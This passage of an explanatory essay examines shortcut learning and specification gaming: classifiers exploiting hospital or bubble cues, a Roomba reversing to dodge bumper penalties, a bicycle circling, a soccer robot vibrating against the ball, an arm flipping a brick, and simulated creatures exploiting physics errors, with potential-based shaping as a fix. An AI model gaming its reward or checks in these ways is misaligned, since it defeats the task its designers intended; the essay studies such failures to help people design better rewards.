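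Preventing the shortcut when taking the pictures is better still. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Thomas Dietterich describes how his project photographed 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with "different bubbles on different days". The classifier did surprisingly well, but a relevance map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, the bubbles wouldn't have matched the classes.

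Researchers can't randomly assign pneumonia to hospitals, but they can choose their training images so that each hospital has the same pneumonia rate, as in the middle row of the table above.

### Is the problem exaggerated?

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real, but argues that people routinely use image networks in new settings with considerable success. If bias were a serious and common problem, he says, it should have made many deployed systems useless. He adds that testing on standard held-out data exposed most of the real cases he knows of. He also considers bias self-limiting, because a system's mistakes in use can become new training examples.

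His point about held-out data depends on where the data come from. He mentions a competition to classify photographs of fish, in which the boat in the picture indicated the type of fish. A network that had seemed to solve the task failed on the organisers' validation set, presumably because those photographs came from other boats. The AUC of 0.931 for pneumonia was also measured on held-out images, but these came from the same two hospitals as the training images, so using the shortcut still raised the score.

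His case is stronger on how much damage the bias does. He cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on another dataset, and notes that none of the classifiers they tested dropped to near zero. The pneumonia network trained on data from two hospitals also remained useful in Indiana. Its AUC there was 0.815, higher than that of the networks trained on data from the NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone, so the extra data probably helped even though it introduced a shortcut. But *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes a network whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset, which is little better than chance if half the scans showed the disease.

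A moderate drop in AUC can also matter a lot in practice. If the network had been set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it would also have flagged about 29% of the patients without pneumonia in new images from the two training hospitals. In Indiana, it would have flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia.

The radiology evidence suggests that many biased models were never deployed. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, cites a review one year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. This partly supports Branwen, since the models weren't widely used. But the bias still wasted a lot of work, so a shortage of failures in hospitals doesn't show that it was harmless. According to the paper, adding more data doesn't necessarily help. It presents a tool for checking X-rays before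 training.

Performance can also fall within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 on one set of patients to 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set continued for almost a year after the first ended, so the drop may be due to changes in the disease or the patients and doesn't by itself prove that the network used a shortcut.

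The claim that bias limits itself holds only if somebody notices the mistakes and adds the right answers to the training data. This is easy for a system that sorts parcels, where a wrong label soon sends a parcel to the wrong place. It is harder when a network misses a disease and nobody examines the patient again for months.

Branwen's main argument is that better data can fix bias but not a wrong objective, and the pneumonia experiment supports the first part. Once the two hospitals had equal rates of disease in the data, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals almost disappeared, with the same network and the same loss. But the researchers had to suspect that the network was using differences between the hospitals before they could balance the data.

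## Why did the Roomba learn to drive backwards?

Custard Smingleigh described the experiment in a single tweet, posted on 8 November 2018 (UTC). According to the copy in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the robot was a Roomba 650, and Smingleigh wanted it to "navigate without bumping into things". Smingleigh rewarded speed and penalised hitting the bumper sensors, so the robot learned to drive backwards instead.

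Smingleigh didn't name the learning algorithm or say how long the training took, what information the neural network received, or how big the penalty was. The column for videos and pictures in *Specification Gaming Examples* is blank for the Roomba, and neither source links to anything Smingleigh added later, so any detailed account of the training is a reconstruction.

Smingleigh also didn't mention whether the robot hit anything while reversing. If it reversed without touching the furniture, it did what Smingleigh wanted. Most people who repeat the story assume that it hit things and that the sensors missed them. They are probably right, since a robot with no bumpers on the back can detect little of what is behind it.

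The set-up is plausible. In 2006 iRobot, which makes the Roomba, published an interface that lets a computer drive the robot and read its sensors. *RoombaNet*, a project page at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a small Linux computer that rides on a Roomba and whose builder used it to control the robot with a neural network. The wheels also allow reversing. Explain that Stuff's *Roomba* describes two large wheels, each with its own motor, that can turn in opposite directions to spin the robot on the spot.

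### Why reversing earned more

Smingleigh wanted to penalise collisions, but the program could only penalise bumper presses. Bumper presses are a good proxy for collisions when a Roomba drives forwards, because most collisions push the front bumper in. When it drives backwards, it hits things with its back, which has no bumper, so the program records nothing and applies no penalty.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on the reward. Suppose the reward per second is the robot's speed in metres per second, minus 5 times the number of bumper presses per second. The robot moves at 0.3 m/s in either direction. On average, it collides with something every 50 seconds going forwards, but every 10 seconds going backwards, when it can't sense what it is about to hit.

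| | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per second | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Bumper presses per second | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reward the program gives | 0.3 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 5 × 0 = 0.3 |
| Reward if every collision counted | 0.3 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.2 |

Training uses only the reward that the program gives, and driving backwards earns more of it. In ten minutes, the forward policy has 12 collisions and earns 120 points, while the backward policy has 60 collisions and earns 180. Driving forwards would be clearly better if every collision counted.

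Raising the penalty in response to the crashes would make things worse, because it would lower the score for driving forwards but not for driving backwards, which never incurs the penalty. At 10 points a press instead of 5, driving forwards would earn only 0.1, while driving backwards would still earn 0.3. Above 15 points a press, the robot would score higher by standing still than by driving forwards, and driving backwards would still score highest.

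Better sensors could fix this, even if they missed most rear collisions. In this example, reversing causes five times as many collisions as driving forwards. If the robot registered more than one in five of its rear collisions, it would record more collisions in reverse than going forwards, so driving forwards would earn more reward whatever the size of the penalty.

The example also assumes that collisions don't slow the robot down. In a real room, a reversing robot might get wedged in a corner, and then the reward for speed could partly make up for the missing sensor. If the robot earned nothing while stuck, it would have to be stuck for a third of the time before its average fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the average for driving forwards. But this depends on how the program measures speed. If it uses the speed set for the motors, or counts wheel turns while the wheels slip on a smooth floor, a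 robot pushing against a wall still earns the full 0.3.

### Two more robots with most of their sensors in front

A much earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved neural networks to drive a real robot, Khepera, around a small walled circuit. Khepera was round and 55 mm across, with six infrared sensors on one side and two on the other that detected nearby objects without touching them.

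The fitness function was Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i), with each quantity scaled between 0 and 1. V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the strongest sensor reading. A robot scores well if it drives fast and straight and keeps away from the walls. It gets the same V for driving backwards as for driving forwards at the same speed.

In each generation, 80 networks took turns controlling the robot. Each one drove for 24 seconds, and then the robot moved at random for 5 seconds so that the next network wouldn't start where the last one stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took 65 hours. Early in every run, the networks came to drive the robot with its six-sensor side in front. Networks that drove it the other way often got it stuck in corners or failed to detect a wall beside it, and they soon disappeared from the population.

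Khepera and the Roomba both had poorer sensing at the back, so poor sensing alone doesn't explain why only the Roomba learned to drive backwards. The difference is probably how much an undetected collision hurt each robot's score. Khepera's circuit was only 8 to 12 cm wide, which left as little as 1.2 cm on each side of the robot. If it failed to detect a wall, it could easily get stuck, and a stuck robot with blocked wheels has a low V. The evolved robots could reach 80 mm/s but never went above 48, which Floreano and Mondada attributed to the sensors updating only every 300 milliseconds. At top speed, the robot would have moved 24 mm between readings.

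The Roomba's bumper gave the robot no warning of an obstacle. It only registered a collision after it happened, and the robot was then penalized. If hitting something with its back rarely stopped the robot, having no bumper there was only an advantage, because those collisions weren't penalized.

A hobbyist called Inq used a version of the same fitness function for a simulated robot and got a result closer to the Roomba's. In *InqEgg*, a thread on the DroneBot Workshop forum, Inq reports that the robots tended to drive backwards, often into a wall, whenever the formula gave positive fitness for it. Inq blames the position of the distance sensors. When the robot reverses, most of them face away from its direction of travel and show the walls getting further away, while only the two at the rear show a wall getting closer. This explanation fits the behaviour, but rerunning the simulation with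 more rear sensors would test it better.

The Roomba story is more believable because someone else saw the same behaviour in a simulation and described the formula that produced it. But robots with blind backs don't always learn to reverse, as the Khepera case shows, and a small change in the room or the formula could determine which way they drive.

### Rewarding only forward speed

The most obvious fix is to count backward speed as negative. In the invented example, reversing at 0.3 m/s would then give a reward of −0.3, well below the 0.2 for driving forwards.

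Inq tried this by letting V range from −1 to 1, and the robots stopped driving backwards for long distances. They could still back off a wall, because fitness was summed over the whole run and a short reverse lowered the total only slightly. But some time later, Inq was still getting robots that ran into a wall and didn't back up.

Inq's new formula may be part of the cause. It multiplies speed by distance from the wall, so a robot pressed against a wall scores about zero. If it backs up, its fitness becomes negative until it starts driving forwards again. A robot that reverses and turns away will do better in the end, but one that reverses without turning will do worse than one that stays put. The robot therefore has to evolve both behaviours before either is much use.

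Even if backward speed counts as negative, the Roomba can avoid the bumper penalty in another way. It could drive forwards in a circle one metre across in the middle of an empty floor. It would never hit anything, so it would earn 0.3, compared with 0.2 for exploring the room. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes a similar case from Matt Kelcey, in which a simulated self-driving car rewarded for speed learned to spin in circles.

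Inq's robots did this too. Floreano and Mondada's formula discourages turning through the term 1 − √Δv, where Δv is the difference in wheel speeds. A difference of 0.25 halves the fitness. When Inq removed the square root, the same difference lowered the fitness by only a quarter, and the robots spent much of their time turning round and round. Exponents well below 1/2 penalize turning more heavily, and with those the robots drove straight into the wall. Inq hadn't found an exponent in between that worked reliably.

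Another forum member, Will, suggested measuring how far the robot gets from its starting point instead of how far its wheels travel. This would catch the circling Roomba, but only if the program waits long enough between measurements. In a tenth of a second, the robot covers 3 cm of its circle, and the straight-line distance is almost the same. After five seconds, it has travelled 1.5 m but is only 1 m from where it started. After a full lap, which takes about ten and a half seconds, it is back where it started and would earn nothing.

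In a simulation, the program has the robot's exact position. A real robot has to estimate it, usually by measuring how far each wheel has turned. Those estimates get worse when the wheels slip, which is quite likely when the robot pushes against an obstacle. The program could then credit the robot with distance it hadn't covered.

### Detecting more of the collisions

Adding a rear bumper addresses the cause more directly. If the bumper worked perfectly, reversing in the example would earn −0.2, and the robot could still back out of a corner without a penalty for going backwards.

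But a bumper only registers objects that push it hard enough and at the right height. The underside of a low sofa might scrape the top of the robot without pressing either bumper, and there might be a gap on each side between the two bumpers. If the robot could go faster by brushing past furniture at those points, it would earn more reward for doing so. But these gaps are much smaller than the back of the robot, and exploiting them would take more precise driving than reversing, so the repair might well be good enough for a vacuum cleaner.

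Another option is to measure the current in the motors. A motor usually draws more current when something blocks the wheel, so this could detect a collision from any direction without extra bumpers. However, thick carpet also raises the current, while a light object such as a plastic cup barely affects it. If the program counts a small rise as a collision, it will penalise the robot for driving on carpet, and the robot may learn to avoid carpet. If the program requires a large rise, the robot can knock over cups without a penalty. If the wheels slip on a polished floor, the motors might not draw much extra current even when the robot is against a wall.

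An accelerometer, which measures sudden changes in movement, would detect a sharp knock from any side but could miss a slow push. Combining it with motor current would help, since the two signals miss different kinds of collision. The designer has to choose a threshold for each signal and should check it against collisions recorded by a person or a camera. The robot's total reward alone wouldn't reveal missed collisions, because each one makes the total higher.

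A designer could also leave the sensors alone and remove the reverse command. In an older experiment, though, a robot without a reverse command still found a way to go backwards.

### The line follower that reversed by turning

In November 2004, at a conference in Hobart, Peter Vamplew presented *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, a study of whether the robot kits were suitable for that purpose. He ran the learning algorithm on the robot itself and applied it to two tasks, with differing results.

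*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case from this work and credits it to Vamplew. The robot had to follow a track and was rewarded for staying on it. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. When it came to a curve, it went backwards along the straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round.

A robot can move backwards by turning if it makes each turn by running one wheel in reverse while the other stays still. Reversing the left wheel swings the robot to the left and moves its middle back a little. Reversing the right wheel then swings it to the right and moves it back again. If the wheels are 12 cm apart and each turn swings the robot through 20 degrees, from 10 degrees on one side of the track to 10 degrees on the other, each turn moves it back by about 2 cm. A pair of turns moves it back by about 4 cm and leaves it pointing the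 way it started. Vamplew's robot may have differed in its details, but its turns must have involved some backward movement, because otherwise alternating them would not have moved it backwards.

The algorithm, called Sarsa, estimates how much future reward the robot can expect from each action in each situation. The name comes from the five things it uses at every step: the state (the situation the robot is in), the action, the reward, the next state and the next action. It updates its estimate Q like this:

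Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The learning rate α controls how far each new experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, for example, a point on the next step is worth 0.9 points now, and a point on the step after that is worth 0.81.

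With that discount, a robot that earns one point on every step can expect a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that follows the track perfectly gets 10, and so does one that zigzags backwards along a straight section, at least if the section is long enough that the steps after it hardly count. The reward therefore gives perfect track-following no advantage. While the robot is still learning, following the curve is worse than zigzagging. If the robot loses the track after five steps and earns nothing afterwards, its total is only about 4.1.

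Unlike the Roomba, Vamplew's robot didn't rely on undetected collisions. Whatever sensor checked the track could have been right every time, because the robot really was on the track, but the reward didn't measure which way it was going.

A reward based on the robot's position would supply that, with points added for each centimetre of progress along the track and taken away for each centimetre lost. But the program would need to know where the robot is, and a light sensor pointed at the floor can only detect whether it is over the line. A camera above the track could supply the position to an outside computer, but that was probably not practical for an autonomous robot that did its own learning on board a Lego kit. Counting wheel turns would be cheaper than using a camera, but the wheels could slip, as on the Roomba.

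A simpler patch is to give points only when the robot chooses the forward action and is on the track. The zigzag then earns nothing, because it consists entirely of turns. With the same discount of 0.9, the totals come out like this:

| Behaviour | Points for every step on the track | Points only for forward steps on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzags backwards along a long straight | 10 | 0 |
| Goes forward one step, zigzags back two, and repeats | 10 | 3.7 |
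| Alternates forward steps and turns round the curve, but loses the track after five steps | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Alternates forward steps and turns round the curve, and stays on the track | 10 | 5.3 |

Under the patched reward, following the track properly scores highest, which wasn't true of the original reward. But a robot that goes one step forward and two turns back still scores higher than one that tries the curve and loses the track after five steps. Unless the robot explores enough to get round the curve reliably, it may end up moving back and forth on the straight. Practising on gentler curves first would help it learn the curve without any change to the reward.

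## Why do rewards added to help a robot so often mislead it?

Reward shaping is a more common way to make a hard task learnable than practising on gentler curves. It adds intermediate rewards that guide the robot towards the task. Designers use it because a reward for success alone can be too rare to learn from. A reinforcement learning agent starts by acting more or less at random, and if it never succeeds by accident, everything it tries scores zero and it can't learn which actions are better.

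Suppose a robot arm has to reach a brick, grasp it and stack it on another brick. If random movement gets each step right one time in a hundred, all three go right about once in a million attempts. At 7.5 seconds an attempt, the first success takes about 87 days on average. If the designer also rewards the arm for reaching the brick, the first reward comes after about 100 attempts, or 12.5 minutes.

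Reward shaping comes from animal training. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of lecture notes, traces it to Skinner's work in 1938. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) mention researchers who used it in the early 1990s to teach robots to press keys and to forage. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and then for bringing them back.

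A dog trainer can stop rewarding trips to the closet once the dog has learned to make them. If the dog kept getting a biscuit for every trip, it might never fetch the slippers. Parr doubts that constantly adjusting the rewards is practical for robots. A reward function usually stays the same throughout training, so the robot still earns reward for the first step long after mastering it. Each intermediate reward is therefore a new proxy that the robot can pursue instead of the goal.

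### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

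By Randløv and Alstrøm's own account, the bicycle never made the journey to the goal. *Specification Gaming Examples* and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* both describe it as circling the goal, which wrongly suggests that it got there but failed to finish.

Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving further away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes it about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, so it earns about 60 points a lap. After 17 laps it has about 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it could earn by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling.

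This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because circling is a slow way to earn points. At 3 metres a second, riding straight earns 3 points a second and circling earns slightly less than 1. An agent that gave most weight to near-term rewards would do better to head for the goal and start circling when it got close. But this agent was also learning to stay upright. Parr points out that if turning towards the goal risks a fall, circling can be the best policy for an agent that also earns a reward for balancing. A steady circle may have been the first thing the agent could do reliably that earned points.

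### A ball, some butter and a pancake

A soccer robot had a similar problem. Its designers added a reward for touching the ball, since a player that never reaches the ball can't score. The robot learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) reported the case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* credits it to David Andre and Astro Teller.

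If a touch is worth 1 point, a goal is worth 100, and the robot can touch the ball five times a second by vibrating, it earns the value of a goal every 20 seconds without having to get the ball past anyone. The designer could reduce the reward for a touch, but Parr notes that these amounts are hard to balance. If a touch is worth only a hundredth of a point, the robot gains little from vibrating, but it also gains little from reaching the ball, so the reward gives it less help with what it needed to learn.

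Christine Barron's simulated robots had trouble when they were rewarded for time near a goal instead of for touching it. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a robot that was supposed to pass the butter earned a reward for being close to its goal, and learned to come close without arriving. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 points for every step it spends close to the goal, and 10 points for delivering the butter, which ends the trial. Waiting nearby for 12 steps earns it 10.8 points, more than delivering the butter at once.

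Her pancake robot earned a reward for every moment the pancake wasn't on the floor, so it learned to throw the pancake into the air as hard as it could. A pancake that leaves the pan at 2 metres a second returns to the same height after 0.4 seconds. At 10 metres a second it takes 2 seconds, so the harder throw earns five times as much reward before the pancake falls below the pan.

Yet the robot could presumably have earned even more by holding the pan level and keeping the pancake in it. So throwing the pancake probably wasn't the best policy even for the reward Barron wrote, but it was a good one for a robot that hadn't yet learned to keep hold of a pancake. If the arm jerks about at random, the pancake will soon fall off, and a slightly more violent jerk will delay that a little. The robot can improve its score by throwing harder, but to learn to hold the pan level it would have to give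 up the throws that have worked so far.

### The arm that flipped the brick

The best-described case is the brick-stacking task in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). A simulated arm with six joints and three fingers had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and put it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

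The arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingertips around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.0 for having the bricks stacked. There were also two rewards that varied smoothly with distance. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first brick. The other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried that brick towards the second one. Popov and colleagues tried four combinations:

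| Rewards given | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | Nothing useful |
| Grasping and stacking | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| All three, plus the two distance rewards | To stack |

So shaping was necessary here, at least when the arm started each attempt with both bricks on the table. But Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures while designing these rewards. In one, the arm was rewarded for reaching and grasping, and learned a grip that was no good for stacking. In another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

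That gap probably came from the 3 cm rule. A real Duplo brick is about 2 cm tall, so a brick resting on another is too low to count as lifted. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 60 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns 60 × 0.25 = 15. If it tries to stack the brick, it might earn nothing for 10 steps while it lowers the brick and lets go, then 1.0 on each of the remaining 50 steps if the bricks stay together. A skilled arm should try. But if a failed attempt earns nothing, trying is only worthwhile when it works more than 15 ÷ 50 = 30% of the time. An untrained arm succeeds less often than that, so it earns more by holding on and never gets the practice it needs to improve. The second distance reward helps because the arm earns it by carrying the brick towards where it needs to go.

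In the third failure, the famous one, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick over instead of lifting it. They add that a fuller description of success would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

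Popov and colleagues could see what the arm was doing, and they fixed the reward. Their trained controllers then stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions. People usually leave this out when they tell the story of the flipped brick, though it affects how much the story proves.

### A reward that cannot pay for going in circles

The bicycle and the soccer robot both earned points by repeating the same behavior. Each time the bicycle completed a circle, it was back where it had started but with a higher score. Ng and colleagues found a general way to design added rewards that prevents this.

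The designer first gives every state a number called its potential, written Φ. States that seem closer to success get a higher potential. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that the potential is −1,000 at the start and 0 at the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, as in the Sarsa formula. If γ is 1, so that later rewards count in full, F is just the change in potential. The agent gains points when it moves to a better state and loses the same number when it moves back. It works like height on a walk in the hills: whichever path you take, you have gained no height when you get back to your front door.

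The same holds with a discount. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The total of the added rewards, with each one discounted according to how late it comes, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The second and third brackets cancel in the same way at γ²Φ(s₂). A sum like this is said to telescope. After n steps, all that remains is

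γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero over time, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, which it can't control. The added rewards therefore change every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy without them is still the best with them. As *Reward Shaping* notes, a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

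On the bicycle's 30-metre circle, with γ = 1, the original reward gave +60 for the first half of the lap and nothing for the second, so each lap added 60 to the total. The potential-based reward gives +60 for the first half and −60 for the second, so a lap adds nothing.

Klassen's slides have a smaller example that includes the reward for the task itself. The bicycle has four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Every step costs 1 point, except that the final step to the goal earns 100. One way to encourage the bicycle is to add 3 points for each forward step along the row. Another is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also 9, so that a forward step adds 3 points and a backward step takes 3 away. With γ = 1, a bicycle that starts at the first position gets these totals:

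| Added reward | Straight to the goal | One step forward and back, then to the goal | 100 such detours, then to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 | −103 |
| +3 for forward steps only | 106 | 107 | 206 |
| Potential-based | 106 | 104 | −94 |

With the one-sided bonus, each detour adds a point, so the robot can always score more by delaying its arrival. Each detour subtracts 2 points under the potential-based reward, as it does with no added reward. The first and last rows differ by 9 in every column, which is the difference in potential between the goal and the starting position.

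The same method works for the soccer robot. If having the ball gives a higher potential than not having it, the robot earns points when it reaches the ball and loses them whenever it lets go, so vibrating earns nothing overall.

### The small print

The formula has to include the discount factor, γ. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out, which is harmless only when γ is 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bicycle moves from a potential of 0 to 3 and back. Without the discount in the formula, it gains 3 now and loses 3 on the next step, which counts as 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so each round trip brings a net gain of 0.3. With the proper formula, it gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and then loses 3, which again counts as 2.7, so the net gain is zero.

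The way a trial ends can also mislead the agent. If a trial stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent keeps whatever potential it had at that point. Suppose the potential is the number of metres gained towards the goal, and the trial ends when the bicycle falls over. A bicycle that rides 40 metres and crashes keeps its 40 points, while one that wobbles on the spot without falling gets none. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every trial, so that a bicycle that crashes loses its 40 points.

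Within these limits, the potential doesn't have to be accurate. The ideal potential for each state is the total reward the agent could still earn from there with the best policy, but a designer who already knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent. Klassen describes an experiment in which an agent had to cross a grid, and each move had a 0.8 probability of going in the intended direction. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8. Ng and colleagues found that potentials of this kind could substantially reduce learning time.

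A bad potential makes learning slower. If a long wall stands between a robot and its goal, a potential based on straight-line distance will draw the robot to the wall, and it may spend a long time there before finding the way round. But going round remains the best policy, and the robot will learn it with enough experience. *Reward Shaping* cites a result by Wiewiora that helps explain this. He showed that adding potential-based rewards has the same benefits as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of how good each state is, and the agent can correct a wrong estimate as it learns.

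Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change to the reward that is not potential-based will make a worse policy come out best in some environment. The change may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know more about that environment to be sure. The final rewards for the brick-stacking arm were not potential-based, since the arm earned more the longer it held the brick, but it still learned to stack.

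The brick-stacking rewards appeared in 2017 and the pancake robot in 2018, so Parr's claim that everybody changed how they did shaping after the 1999 paper seems too strong.

### What the theorem cannot repair

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping won't change the best policy for the base reward, the reward for the task itself, so shaping can't correct a base reward that is wrong. The Roomba's penalty for bumper presses was part of its base reward, so driving backwards would still have been the best policy with shaping added. The line follower's zigzag would still have been as good as following the track.

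*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a story from Alex Irpan about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The reward depended on how far the nail went in, and the robot punched the nail with its own limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard the story from someone else and hadn't seen a video, but it illustrates the problem well. A potential-based reward for picking up the hammer would have helped even less, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, and the researcher wanted to make hammering better than punching. The remedy would be a base reward that counts the nail's progress only while the hand is holding the hammer.

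Whether better shaping could have prevented the flipped brick depends on which reward contained the error. In Popov and colleagues' account, the wrong reference point was in the grasping reward, which was only there to help. Had that reward been potential-based, flipping the brick might have slowed the arm down, but it wouldn't have earned more reward than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues describe the height of the bottom face as if it were the objective of the whole task. In that case, flipping the brick would satisfy the objective, and careful shaping wouldn't help.

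In another of Irpan's second-hand stories, the same kind of error was in the target. A simulated arm had to reach a point above a table, but the program defined the point relative to the table, and nothing held the table in place. The arm learned to slam the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. The distance from the arm to the target was small, so a potential based on that distance would also have rewarded this result.

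### Doing without the extra rewards

Popov and colleagues also varied where the arm started, beginning some attempts with the brick already in its gripper so that only the stacking remained. This improved the results with all three shaped rewards. Some controllers now learned the whole task from a reward for only grasping and stacking, though the arm still learned nothing from the stacking reward by itself.

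They then started attempts at random points along a trained controller's path through the task. Some attempts began just before success, where even clumsy movements could stack the bricks, and others began further back. With these starting points and only the stacking reward, all the controllers learned the task within a million steps, which Popov and colleagues estimated at less than an hour on 16 robots. With the full set of shaped rewards and ordinary starting positions, learning took up to 10 million steps.

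Unlike potential-based shaping, this adds no new proxy for the arm to exploit, so it avoids the problem. But somebody has to supply the path. Popov and colleagues took theirs from a controller they had already trained, and suggested a human demonstrator as an alternative. That is reasonable for stacking bricks, but not for a task that nobody can do yet. The method also wouldn't correct a stacking reward that was wrong.

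### More recent rewards

Mistakes of this kind continued after the early experiments. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. These flaws don't prove that any car exploited them, but they suggest that specialists still find reward functions hard to write.

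Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial on training robots in simulation, has an example that resembles the Roomba. Small wheeled robots called Jetbots had to drive in a commanded direction. The reward was the robot's forward speed multiplied by a number for how well its heading matched the command. When the command pointed behind a robot and the robot reversed, both numbers were negative, so the reward was positive. For example, a speed of −0.5 and a match of −1 gave a reward of +0.5, the same as for turning round and driving forwards at the same speed, and the Jetbots learned to reverse.

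According to the tutorial, this may be fine, since the robots did go where they were told. If the designer wanted them to face the way they were going, the simplest fix would be to count a negative speed as zero. Potential-based shaping would not help here, because the product was the entire reward, not an addition to an existing reward.

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward function. This saves typing, and the model may well include a penalty for riding the bicycle away from the goal. But a reward that gives 60 points a lap will produce the same circles whether a person or a model wrote it, and a reward function that looks sensible can still refer to the wrong face of a brick.

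## What happens when the flaw is in the simulator, the game or the test?

A designer can reward the right thing and still get the wrong behaviour if there is a flaw in the simulated world where a robot learns, the game that supplies the score, or the test that checks the result.

Researchers often start with a simulator because it runs much faster than real time. But its physics is only approximate, and an error too small to notice in ordinary motion can be very useful to a simulated creature that moves oddly.

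### Creatures that fell over and twitched

Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, evolved simulated animals made of connected blocks, along with the neural networks that moved their joints. Creatures evolved for walking were scored on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the creatures at first grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault to travel further.

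Falling works well because the trial is short. When a creature 10 metres tall tips over, its middle moves about 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres a second over a ten-second trial. A creature that shuffles at 0.3 metres a second covers only 3 metres in that time. Over a hundred seconds, the same fall would average 0.05 metres a second, and the shuffler would win. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that a tall one was already lying on the ground.

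The simulated physics was fine in this case, since a real tower would fall the same way. But Sims's swimming creatures exploited an error in the physics. His simulator first used the Euler method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats each part's speed and the forces on it as constant during a step. This is accurate enough for slow movements, but with fast ones the errors add up, and some creatures reached unrealistic speeds in the water by quickly twitching small body parts.

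A weight on a frictionless spring shows how the errors can create energy. With the Euler method, each step multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. A real spring would gain nothing. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy every second. If it swings ten times a second, its energy grows about 51-fold every second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the example shows why twitching could pay so much better than slow strokes.

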